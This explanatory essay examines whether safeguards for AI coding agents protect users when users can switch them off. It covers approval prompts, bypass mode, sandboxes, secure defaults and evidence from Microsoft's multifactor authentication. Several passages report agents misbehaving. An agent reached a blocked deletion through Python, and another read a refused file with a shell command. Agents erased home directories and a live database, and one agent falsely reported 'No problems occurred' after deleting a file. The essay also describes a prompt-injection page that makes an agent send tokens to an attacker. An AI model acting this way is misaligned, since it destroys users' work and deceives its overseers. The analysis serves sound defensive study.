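# Do AI agent safeguards that users can switch off provide real protection?

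## What these safeguards are, how users switch them off, and what counts as protection

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks. It may run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money, and some of the damage it can do is irreversible. Companies that sell agents therefore build in safeguards. The most familiar is the approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Most products also let users turn these prompts off, and people disagree about how much protection an optional safeguard provides. Some call it security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Others argue that most users keep the default setting, so a protective default still shields them. A third group would replace the user's decision with an automatic check.

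Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's own machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of such agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In one of them, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because the command line reads a bare tilde as shorthand for that directory. These reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because people don't report sessions that go smoothly.

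### The agent loop and the approval prompt

A coding agent consists of a model and a program around it, which engineers call the harness. The user types a task, and the harness sends it to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to do one thing, such as read a file or run a command. The harness checks the request, carries it out if it passes, and returns the result to the model, which proposes its next action. A session can go through hundreds of these rounds.

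The harness executes each action, so a check there can block an action even when the model ignores its instructions. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that written instructions affect what the model attempts, while permission rules determine what the program allows. The harness can apply such rules to its own tools for reading and editing files. It can check a shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes, against a list of patterns. It can also run the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach.

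In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user reviews most actions. For example, the model might change some code and then propose `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's automated tests. Claude Code checks the command against the user's deny rules, then the rules that require a prompt, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. If no rule matches, Claude Code pauses, because `npm test` is not on its built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, that run without a prompt. It shows the command with the description "Run the test suite" and asks whether to proceed. The user can approve this one run, choose "don't ask again", which also approves later commands of the form `npm test *`, approve the command and switch the session to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user, or refuse. If the user approves, Claude Code runs the command and returns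 the output to the model. If the user refuses without comment, the agent's turn stops. If the user refuses and types a comment, Claude Code sends it to the model as the reason and lets the model continue.

The user has to judge all this from the text of the command, which may show little about its effects. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file specifies as its test. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine in a prompt, though approving it authorizes any code in the file. They also describe a project with a malicious dependency (outside code the project relies on). The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the build reads the user's login key and changes their shell settings.

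### From a single approval to no prompts at all

Opting out means switching off or weakening a safeguard that was on by default. Users can do this to different degrees. Approving one action doesn't affect later ones, so the user sees the same prompt the next time the agent runs `npm test`.

When a user chooses "Don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule in the project's settings. The rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository, the folder that holds the project and its history. An asterisk in the rule stands for any further text, so `npm test` runs without a prompt whatever options follow it. Anthropic offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

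Users can also write their own allow rules, which are standing permissions for a type of command to run without a prompt. They can make these rules as broad as they like. `Bash(git log *)` lets the agent read a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` lets it run every command of the version-control program git, including those that discard work. Teams can store such rules with their shared code, so a developer may work under a rule that a colleague wrote.

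A session-wide grant allows every action of one kind until the session ends. In Claude Code, a user can approve all file edits for the session, or switch to a mode that also accepts common file operations such as moving and copying.

Bypass mode, often called YOLO mode, lets the agent act without approval prompts or an automatic reviewer. In Claude Code, the user must deliberately turn it on, either by starting the program with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or by enabling the mode in settings. As of September 2026, Anthropic did not let a project's own settings file start a terminal session in bypass mode. An employer can also remove the option. Deny rules still block actions in this mode, and the program still prompts before deletions it recognizes as aimed at critical locations, unless the user turns off that prompt too. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass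 mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake cannot reach the user's real files.

OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, separates turning off approval prompts from turning off the sandbox, a distinction the word "bypass" tends to obscure. A user can tell Codex never to ask for approval but keep the sandbox, in which case the agent does what it can within the sandbox's limits. The `--yolo` flag removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

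The grants also differ in how long they last, and few narrow unless the user acts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of runtime approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026. They object that "always allow" clicks and session-wide grants only widen what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. This slightly overstates the problem for Claude Code, whose users can open a list of their rules and delete any of them, but the criticism holds when nobody does. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to permanently revoke folder access from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. They also found that ChatGPT's ordinary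 chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission policy, and they found no way to grant it in advance.

### Why allowing Python allows almost anything

An allow rule for one program permits more than a session-wide grant when that program is a general interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any code it receives, and that code can delete files, read passwords, open network connections and start other programs.

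Suppose a user tires of prompts for small scripts and allows `Bash(python *)`. Claude Code checks each part of a compound command separately, so `python report.py && rm -rf data` still needs permission for the second part, which deletes the data folder. But the agent can delete the same folder with a single Python command, which the rule allows because it begins with "python". In the reports they collected, Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in filters that block `rm` but not Python's own function for removing files or the many other ways to get the same result. An agent may work around a filter without malice, simply because it is trying to clean up a folder and its first method was blocked.

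Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes interpreter rules as "essentially equivalent in practice" to a rule allowing any shell command. Auto mode suspends such rules because they would let commands skip the reviewing model, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. The same problem arises with tools that run other commands. A rule allowing `devbox run *`, meant for work inside a development environment, also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. Naming the inner command in the rule, as in `devbox run npm test`, prevents this but requires a separate rule for each command.

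So a user can have prompts switched on, see them regularly, and still have given away most of what they could stop.

### What the main coding agents do by default in December 2026

Claude Code's default mode changed during the year. In March, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automatic reviewer as a research preview, Claude Code still asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default. On August 14, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode. From version 2.1.283 onward, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in general, both in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Users who had already set a different default kept it. The user still has to turn on the sandbox, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that it limits only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing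 tools run outside it.

Codex takes the opposite approach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, by default, the agent edits files and runs commands freely inside the current workspace, within a sandbox that the operating system enforces and with network access off. It asks the user when it needs to go beyond those limits. An alternative setting sends these requests to a reviewing model, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as a replacement for manual approval at the sandbox boundary. In the ChatGPT desktop app, the ordinary asking mode is always available, but automatic review and full access appear in the menu only after the user enables them in settings. In November, Bolin's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026) still described an agent running commands within file and network limits that the user controls.

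Earlier in 2026, Zhong and colleagues compared these two products with four others. Their description of Claude Code as asking before edits is already out of date, and their entries for the other four may be too.

| Agent | Default treatment of actions | Sandbox for shell commands | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A second model reviews actions in place of the user | Off until the user turns it on | Anthropic, late 2026 |
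| Codex | Works freely in the workspace; asks the user before going beyond it or using the network | On | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Cursor | Built-in tools edit files inside and outside the project without asking | On, with an offer to rerun failed commands outside it | Zhong and colleagues, earlier in 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Built-in tools ask before edits in the project and refuse access outside it | Off until the user turns it on | Zhong and colleagues, earlier in 2026 |
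| VS Code Copilot | Built-in tools ask before edits in the project and refuse access outside it | Off until the user turns it on | Zhong and colleagues, earlier in 2026 |
| OpenCode | Built-in tools edit the project freely and ask before reaching outside it | None | Zhong and colleagues, earlier in 2026 |

What users lose by opting out therefore depends on the tool. A Claude Code user who switches from the default to bypass mode loses an automatic reviewer, but already didn't have to answer routine prompts. A Codex user who picks full access loses a boundary that applied whether or not anyone was paying attention. Even with that boundary in place, an agent can damage the workspace, which it is free to use. The reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered include cases where agents used this kind of access to overwrite credential files and discard work that the user had not yet saved to the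 project's history.

### Measuring protection

A safeguard gives real protection to the extent that it prevents harm, compared with having no safeguard. A prompt that appears a thousand times and stops only harmless commands scores zero. A simple formula keeps the parts of the question separate:

remaining harm = H × (1 + k) × (1 − c × r)

Suppose one company's agents would attempt 100 dangerous actions a year with no safeguard, and each would do one unit of damage. Then H, the harm with no safeguard, is 100.

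Coverage, c, is the share of dangerous actions that the agents attempt while the safeguard is on. If they attempt 60 of the 100 while it is on, c is 0.6. An action that an allow rule permits without a prompt counts among the other 40, even if prompts still appear for everything else. A broad allow rule for Python can therefore lower c a lot, even if the user never turns on bypass mode.

The catch rate, r, is the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard stops, out of those that reach it. If users refuse half of the dangerous actions they are asked to approve, r is 0.5. When 60 of 100 dangerous actions reach the safeguard, it stops 30 at this rate, and 70 units of harm remain.

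The last factor, k, is the rise in dangerous actions that comes from feeling protected. If developers who trust the prompts give their agents riskier jobs, and the agents attempt 110 dangerous actions instead of 100, k is 0.1. The safeguard covers 66 of those actions and stops 33, so 77 units of harm remain and the real protection falls from 30 percent to 23 percent. If k were large enough, more than 100 units of harm would remain, and the company would be better off without the safeguard.

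The share of dangerous actions a safeguard blocks is its coverage multiplied by its catch rate, so a high rate for one cannot make up for a very low rate for the other. A reviewer that checks 30 percent of dangerous actions and blocks 90 percent of those will block only 27 percent overall, and swapping the two rates gives the same result.

The quantity c is the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard covers, which can differ from the share of users who keep it on. Suppose nine of ten developers keep the prompts on, and each of their agents attempts one dangerous action a year. The tenth uses bypass mode and leaves the agent working overnight, and that agent attempts eleven. Ninety percent of the users have the safeguard, but it covers only 9 of the 20 dangerous actions, so c is 0.45. In other cases, c can be higher than the share of users. If people who bypass the prompts mostly do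 so inside disposable containers, as Anthropic recommends, their agents may attempt very little that could hurt anyone.

The catch rate describes only the people who still have the safeguard on. They may read prompts more closely than those who switched it off, so a test on a random sample of users could misestimate the rate. A refusal also counts as protection only if the harm doesn't happen anyway. Zhong and colleagues found agents that were refused a file by the built-in file reader and then read it with a shell command.

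H also depends on which safeguards are being tested. The right baseline for testing the Codex prompts alone is Codex with its sandbox but no prompts. For testing the prompts and sandbox together, it is Codex with neither.

The formula leaves out the time a safeguard takes and the legitimate work it interrupts. It also gives every harm the same weight, although some are much worse than others. Of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected that indicate whether the user could recover, 31 percent describe damage that was easy to repair and 40 percent describe damage that was partly or wholly permanent. The formula therefore overrates a safeguard that catches many small slips but misses the occasional wiped drive.

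The formula's other simplification is to apply k to every action, including those that agents attempt with the safeguard off. Someone who has switched the prompts off presumably does not feel protected by them. If the extra risk-taking happens only where the safeguard is on, remaining harm becomes H × [(1 − c) + c × (1 + k) × (1 − r)], with c measured before any change in behavior. For the company above, that gives 73 units instead of 77. The simpler formula therefore slightly overstates remaining harm whenever k is above zero.

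## The case that prompts users can switch off are security theater

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, distinguishes actual security, which depends on how likely a harm is and how much a countermeasure reduces that risk, from the feeling of being secure. His example is the radio tags that a hospital strapped to newborns' ankles, which set off an alarm if a baby left the maternity ward. Kidnappers took about one in every 375,000 babies born in the United States, so the tags could prevent very few kidnappings. Schneier thought hospitals used them mainly to reassure mothers.

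He doesn't condemn the tags for that. He argues that a little theater helps when people feel less safe than they are, because it brings the feeling closer to the facts, but does harm when it makes them feel safer than they are. An approval prompt might usefully calm a nervous beginner working on a throwaway project, but it is harder to defend on those grounds when the agent can reach a company's live database.

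Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, adds that people's sense of security stops matching their actual security when they see too few successes and failures to learn from. Approval prompts have this problem. A developer who approves two hundred harmless commands sees nothing go wrong and doesn't learn whether they would have caught a dangerous one. Users do at least notice deleted files. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that indicate whether the user knew about the harm, 83 percent of users noticed it immediately. In another 8 percent, the affected user never found out, typically because someone had silently stolen a password or key.

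Agent prompts are security theater, the argument goes, because people approve them without reading, a prompt doesn't show what people would need to know to decide, the prompts are off when agents run longest, and the approvals leave a record that looks like oversight.

### Approving without reading

In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, a May 2026 post for the software company Granola, Jim Fisher describes how attention to permission prompts fades. Claude Code asks to write a script, which is harmless, so he approves. It asks to run the script, and he reads it and approves. The script has a bug, so the agent edits it and asks again. After a handful of rounds in which every request was fine, he approves the next one because it probably is too.

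Developers report similar habits in surveys. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64 percent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, 61 percent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half believed they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default.

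Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behavior, and someone who clicks without looking may not remember how often they do it. The surveys also offer some evidence that people take more care with risky requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests. Wu and colleagues found that approval without reading was least common, at 21 percent, for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files.

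But knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something unread, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts without reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts, though a careful user would also approve most of them if nearly all the commands are safe.

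### Commands that hide their effects

Even a developer who reads every prompt can unknowingly approve an attack. For example, an agent may propose `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust along with its dependencies. Any of these dependencies can include a script that runs on the developer's machine during the build. The login key theft described by Zhong and colleagues works this way. The prompt looks the same after a dependency is compromised as it did before.

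To judge this request properly, the developer would have to read the build script of every direct and indirect dependency. Refusing isn't practical either, because nobody can run the program without building it.

Long commands are also hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from Codex after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The agent proposed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, edited it with the text tool `sed`, and searched the result. One option was to approve the script and never be asked again about `sed -i`, which can rewrite other files too. A user who just wanted one word changed could easily miss how much that option allowed.

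Users may not be able to rely on the agent's own account of its actions. In one of the reports, an agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63 percent of practitioners doubted that agents were always doing what they claimed. The software vendor Grith points out that when an attacker has hidden instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, the user has to judge the resulting request without having seen those instructions.

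Inattention is therefore a slightly smaller problem than it seems. If nobody can judge `cargo build` from the prompt, a developer who skims the prompt loses nothing. Reading it helps when the danger is visible in the command, as when the command deletes a folder by name.

### Long runs without prompts

A prompt stops the agent until someone answers, so a developer who leaves an agent working overnight with prompts on may find in the morning that it has been waiting since the first unfamiliar command. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes reviewing each command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. People therefore have the strongest reason to switch prompts off when they don't intend to watch the agent.

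Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic study in which experienced users turned to automatic approval more often and the longest runs exceeded forty minutes. These users also interrupted their agents more often, so some had replaced approval with another kind of supervision.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without reading them. They were no more likely to use other safeguards, and this held in all 110 comparisons the researchers made between types of work and types of protection.

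Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 cases that Zhong and colleagues collected. In one, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its delete protection so it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The collection can't show how much bypassing the prompts increases the risk.

### A record that looks like oversight

Grith uses the phrase "approval theatre" for a routine in which the agent asks for permission, the developer approves, and a log records the action as approved by the user. The log entry looks the same whether the developer studied the command for a minute or pressed Enter while reading email.

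Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) extends the complaint to company policy. When companies promise in governance documents to keep a human in the loop, this usually means that a person clicks yes. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber calls the approval step a formality that users push through to keep working. These are opinions, some from vendors, but the basic point needs little evidence, because an approval log records only clicks and a manager can't tell from it which ones involved any thought.

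Schneier noted in 2007 that ankle tags on newborns also protected a hospital against lawsuits, even if they prevented few abductions. A record of the user's approval might similarly protect a vendor or employer after an accident.

### How much depends on the off switch

If a vendor removed the switch and made its agent ask before every command, developers would still skim the prompts, a prompt for `cargo build` would still not show the scripts it runs, and the log would still fill with approvals. People who now use bypass mode would have to answer hundreds of prompts and would probably read them no more carefully than anyone else. Only the complaint about long, unsupervised runs depends on users being able to opt out. The rest of the argument applies to any system that asks for approval one command at a time, so someone who accepts that argument has little reason to want mandatory prompts.

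The complaint about hidden effects also depends on what the prompt displays. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that lets the agent run `cargo build` without asking. If a script then tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS blocks it and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. Most developers can answer that question. Claude Code provides some evidence that people push back when they understand what they are deciding. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of its permission requests, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

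Wang and colleagues accept much of the criticism and describe users as "OK-button machines". They still regard human approval as indispensable, because some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. For example, whether an agent can safely delete every `.tmp` file in a project depends on what the user keeps in those files. On this view, the way to fix prompts that people ignore is to ask better questions and ask them less often.

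### Weak protection or theater

Critics also use "theater" in two senses. Schneier, quoted in Mother Jones (2009), applies the word to measures that do nothing to improve security, such as ID checks in office lobbies. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) defines it more loosely, to include measures that improve security by an insignificant amount.

Approval prompts are probably not theater in the strict sense. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer. Anyone who sees that request can refuse it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 34 percent of developers gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in. Some may have spotted the command in the agent's output rather than in a prompt, but it would be surprising if prompts had never helped. In the earlier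 formula, coverage times catch rate may be low, but it is above zero. None of the four steps settles whether it is low enough to meet the looser definition, so it would have to be measured.

Security theater also has to make people feel safer, and many developers don't. In the same survey, 62 percent were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, and 68 percent about leaked secrets. Yet 63 percent said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64 percent often approved some type of action without close review. More than a quarter of the respondents must have done both, so they were relying, at least in part, on a check that they often didn't carry out. A manager or customer who sees only the policy is even less likely to notice this.

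### Is bypass mode safer?

Fisher thinks the asking mode is worse than bypass mode. He imagines one colleague, Bob, who keeps the prompts on, and another, Alice, who runs Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Fisher would worry more about Bob, whose reluctance to use the flag suggests that his machine holds credentials he doesn't trust the agent with. Bob is trying to check every action himself, and eventually he will miss one.

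Fisher's alternative is "auth, not approval", by which he means limiting what the agent's credentials can do. Companies already treat employees this way. Nobody reads each script an employee writes, but the company's services check every request against a policy. If an agent's database credential is read-only, the database rejects a deletion no matter how the agent words the command or how tired the developer is.

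In April 2026, an agent running in Cursor deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS with a single request to the hosting provider, according to the newsletter NextGen Operator. The deletion took nine seconds, and the company had to restore its data from a three-month-old copy. A credential without permission to delete databases would have prevented this.

But Fisher's comparison changes two things at once, because Alice has no prompts and also has limited credentials. Invented figures can separate the two effects. Suppose each colleague's agent would attempt 100 equally harmful actions a year on an unprotected machine, limited credentials would make 80 of them impossible, and prompts would stop 30 percent of whatever remains possible.

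| | Ordinary credentials | Limited credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on | 70 harmful actions (Bob) | 14 |
| Bypass mode | 100 | 20 (Alice) |

Alice does much better than Bob, as Fisher expects, but only because of her credentials. If Bob adopted the same credentials and kept his prompts, he would do better than Alice. He would do worse than her only if feeling protected raised the number of dangerous attempts by more than 43 percent, enough to cancel out the 30 percent that the prompts stop.

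Fisher answers that bypass mode forces people to set up proper limits. It may have that effect on a careful engineer, but anyone can turn on the flag without changing their credentials. The survey by Wu and colleagues is some evidence against his claim, since developers who granted more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards, though it asked about autonomy in general and not about bypass mode. Limited credentials also don't protect files on the user's own machine, because an agent can erase the home directory without a password to any outside service.

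### Willison's case for sandboxes

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues both for always using bypass mode and for never using it. He finds that Claude Code feels like a different product without prompts. In one session, he told it to get a text-recognition model working on unfamiliar hardware while he had breakfast. It succeeded in 40 minutes with three more messages from him. With the default prompts of the time, he would have had to watch and approve every few steps.

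Willison fears prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. He cites a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who wrote a web page that posed as a request for debugging help. The page could trick an agent that read it into searching the machine for access tokens and sending them to the attacker's server. Willison considers an agent especially exposed when it can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world.

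Willison recommends running agents without permission prompts inside a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. He says limiting the files an agent can reach is easy, but limiting its network connections is much harder. Network limits matter because an agent that can't contact an attacker can't send them what it has read. Willison also trusts sandboxes more than AI reviewers because a sandbox enforces fixed rules.

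Willison had not changed his mind by the summer of 2026. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed with Anthropic that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behavior. He wanted a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) endorsed Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restrict and monitor them, and keep home directories and login keys out of their reach. A January 2026 forum post, *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, similarly argues for first setting a limit on the damage an agent can do, then working as productively as possible within that limit.

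Willison and Fisher therefore defend bypass mode for people who have already restricted what the agent can reach. For everyone else, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the mode "unsafe in most situations". The article describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability and some tasks need access to the network or the host machine.

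That maintenance also gives users a reason to switch off the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues link 41 of their reports to sandboxes poorly suited to the work, including some that blocked tests and builds. Repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox lead some users to disable it altogether. A developer who turned off prompts because the sandbox made them unnecessary, then disables the sandbox to get a build working, has neither the prompts nor the sandbox for protection.

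## The case that protective defaults still shield most users

Defenders of protective defaults worry about people who, unlike the engineers Willison and Fisher write for, can't set up a sandbox or restrict a credential. They argue that most people keep the settings they start with, and that those who never open a settings page are often the least able to judge the risk. A safeguard can also prevent a lot of harm without binding everyone. Suppose nine in ten users keep one that stops half of the dangerous actions it covers. If their agents are about as risky as anyone else's, it prevents 45 percent of the harm, even though any of those users could have switched it off.

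This argument comes from account security. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote that many companies have no security experts, and often no IT team, and that these companies are often the most vulnerable. They have nobody who could act on advice to turn on a protection, but a protective default covers them even before they have heard of the problem.

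### Why people keep the settings they start with

Psychologists call people's tendency to stick with a preselected option the default effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) recounts two well-known results. In a study of organ donation, 82 percent of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, and 42 percent did when it wasn't. In a study of retirement plans, 86 percent of new employees joined when the plan was preselected, and 50 percent did when they had to choose it themselves.

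Researchers usually give three explanations:

- **Effort.** Keeping a default takes no work, while changing it means finding the setting and weighing the options.
- **Implied recommendation.** People read the default as advice from whoever set it, so it has less influence on those who distrust that source.
- **Reference point.** People treat the default as something they already have, and losing it feels worse than never having had it. A developer who starts with prompts on may see bypass mode as giving up protection, while one who starts without them may see prompts as an added nuisance.

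*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, that came to about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were negative. Sampling error accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. Defaults had more influence on consumer purchases and less on environmental choices. They also had more influence when independent raters judged that the design implied a recommendation or established a reference point. The effort required to opt out made no detectable difference, but few of the studies had varied it. Governments and companies do vary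 it. Chile, for example, once replaced a checkbox for opting out of organ donation with a notarized statement.

The average may also be too high if researchers tend to publish only their successes. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary so much. Later disputes concerned "nudges", a broader group of techniques that steer people's choices without removing any options. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed a large collection of nudge studies in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their corrected average as 0.04 standard deviations and another team's as roughly zero. Those averages mix defaults with other techniques, so they don't refute the default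 effect, but they are a good reason to prefer retention figures from an actual product to a general average.

The effect of a default also depends on what it is compared with. In the organ donation study, a third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent chose to donate. The rate was only three points higher when donation was the default, so most of the 40-point gap between the two defaults came from the default of not donating. For agents, this suggests that, compared with making each new user decide, shipping with the safeguard off could do more harm than shipping with it on does good.

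Better evidence supports the claim that defaults matter most to people who know least. In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) used field data and several preregistered studies and found that a wide variety of nudges had more influence on people with lower incomes and social status, less knowledge of the subject or weaker numerical skills. Preselecting a good option therefore helped these people more than it helped experts.

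### CISA's secure-by-default principle

*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies in other countries, applies this reasoning to software. It asks makers to ship products that are "secure by default", meaning that they resist common attacks as soon as they are installed, without extra charges or configuration. Customers can still loosen the settings, but the product should make them "acutely aware" that doing so raises their risk unless they add other protections. The October 2023 edition states that its principles also apply to AI systems.

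Many makers instead ship convenient settings and publish a "hardening guide" that lists what customers should tighten. CISA objects that many organizations don't know these guides exist, that some guides require expertise their readers lack, and that attackers can use them to find weak points. It proposes that makers ship products with safe settings and publish "loosening guides", which explain in plain language which settings a customer might want to relax and what each change risks. CISA wants the customer's senior executives to weigh those trade-offs.

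A loosening guide for a coding agent might appear beside the option to run Python without asking and warn users how much that option allows. Anthropic's advice to use bypass mode only in isolated containers is a loosening guide of sorts. But one developer usually decides in the middle of a task, and can turn on bypass mode without reading the advice.

CISA's principle supports protective defaults more than it supports approval prompts. The agency wants to move the burden of security from customers to makers, and it notes that every new setting adds to the user's mental load. It recommends repeated alerts, like a seat-belt chime, when a system is in an unsafe state, but warns makers not to cause alert fatigue. A prompt before every unfamiliar command is on by default but still leaves each security decision to the customer.

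### Microsoft's security defaults

The closest software precedent is Microsoft's security defaults, a package of settings for the accounts that employees use to sign in to its business services. Microsoft says the package is for organizations that want better security but don't know where to start.

The package requires all users to register for multifactor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, to the password. Administrators must provide this second proof at every sign-in. Other users provide it only when Microsoft considers it necessary, based on factors such as their location and device. The package also blocks older sign-in methods that don't support a second proof, and requires the proof from anyone who manages the organization's cloud services.

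Before Microsoft introduced security defaults, very few of its business customers used multifactor authentication. In 2017, after promotional campaigns, usage was 0.7 percent of monthly active users. Microsoft made the feature free for all customers in 2018, but a year later usage had reached only 1.8 percent. In October 2019, it began turning on security defaults for new customers, and more than 80 percent left them on. In 2022, it began extending them to existing customers, and more than 94 percent of those kept them on. By November 2023, multifactor usage had passed 37 percent, and security defaults accounted for more than half of it.

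Price alone can't explain that rise, because the feature had been free for a year with little effect. The pandemic probably contributed, as Microsoft acknowledges, since companies were moving to remote work at the same time.

The 94 percent retention figure comes from organizations that Microsoft selected partly because they had never changed their security settings, so they had already shown that they tend to keep defaults. But some of the organizations that switched the package off did so to become safer, because a customer has to disable security defaults before using Conditional Access, Microsoft's more flexible set of sign-in rules.

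### Was the comparison controlled?

Microsoft credits security defaults with an 80 percent reduction in compromised accounts, but it has described the comparison in three ways.

| Source | Organizations with security defaults | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Weinert, May 2022 | More than 30 million organizations | All of Microsoft's business customers |
| Microsoft, November 2023 | Almost seven million new and existing customers | Customers without security defaults |
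| Chik (2023), in *Identity at Microsoft Ignite* | Almost seven million existing customers | Apparently the same customers before the change |

These are different measurements, so it would be a coincidence if all three came to 80 percent. The figures come from Microsoft's internal data, and none of the three accounts mentions random assignment or adjustment for differences between the groups.

The groups did differ. Microsoft began the 2022 rollout with organizations that weren't actively using older sign-in methods, which it says account for most sign-in attempts that lead to a compromise. These organizations may have been safer to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of the defaults. Other differences would make the benefit look smaller. Small companies without IT staff were more exposed than average, according to Weinert, and the comparison group included customers with stricter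 protection through Conditional Access. The 80 percent figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of what the defaults achieved, and it could be too high or too low.

The evidence that multifactor authentication itself works is stronger. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied Microsoft business accounts over five months in 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers used the results to estimate the share of accounts that attackers had taken over across the whole customer base. The estimate was about 1 in 100 without multifactor authentication and about 8 in 100,000 with it, a reduction of 99.22 percent. This comparison wasn't randomized either, and the organizations that adopted the protection may have been more careful in other ways.

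A second test by Meyer and colleagues largely avoids that problem. They examined 7,861 protected accounts that attackers had tried to enter with leaked passwords. Multifactor authentication stopped 98.6 percent of these attacks. Careful password habits can't explain the result, because the attackers already had the right passwords. The test therefore directly measures the catch rate in the earlier formula.

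Microsoft's experience supports the argument. Few customers turned the protection on themselves, but most kept it when it was on by default, and it works very well. Even allowing for considerable bias in the 80 percent figure, the benefit is probably large.

### From account settings to approval prompts

Multifactor authentication protects an account without relying on its owner's good judgment. A thief who steals the password still can't sign in without the owner's phone, even if the owner knows nothing about security. An approval prompt, by contrast, stops a dangerous command only if the user recognizes the danger and refuses.

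Two defaults that users leave on equally often can differ greatly in how much they protect. As a hypothetical example, suppose 94 percent of attacks on accounts and 94 percent of dangerous agent actions meet a safeguard that users left on. If multifactor authentication stops 98.6 percent of the attacks it meets, it prevents about 93 percent of all attacks. If developers refuse one in five of the dangerous commands that approval prompts show them, the prompts prevent only about 19 percent of all dangerous actions.

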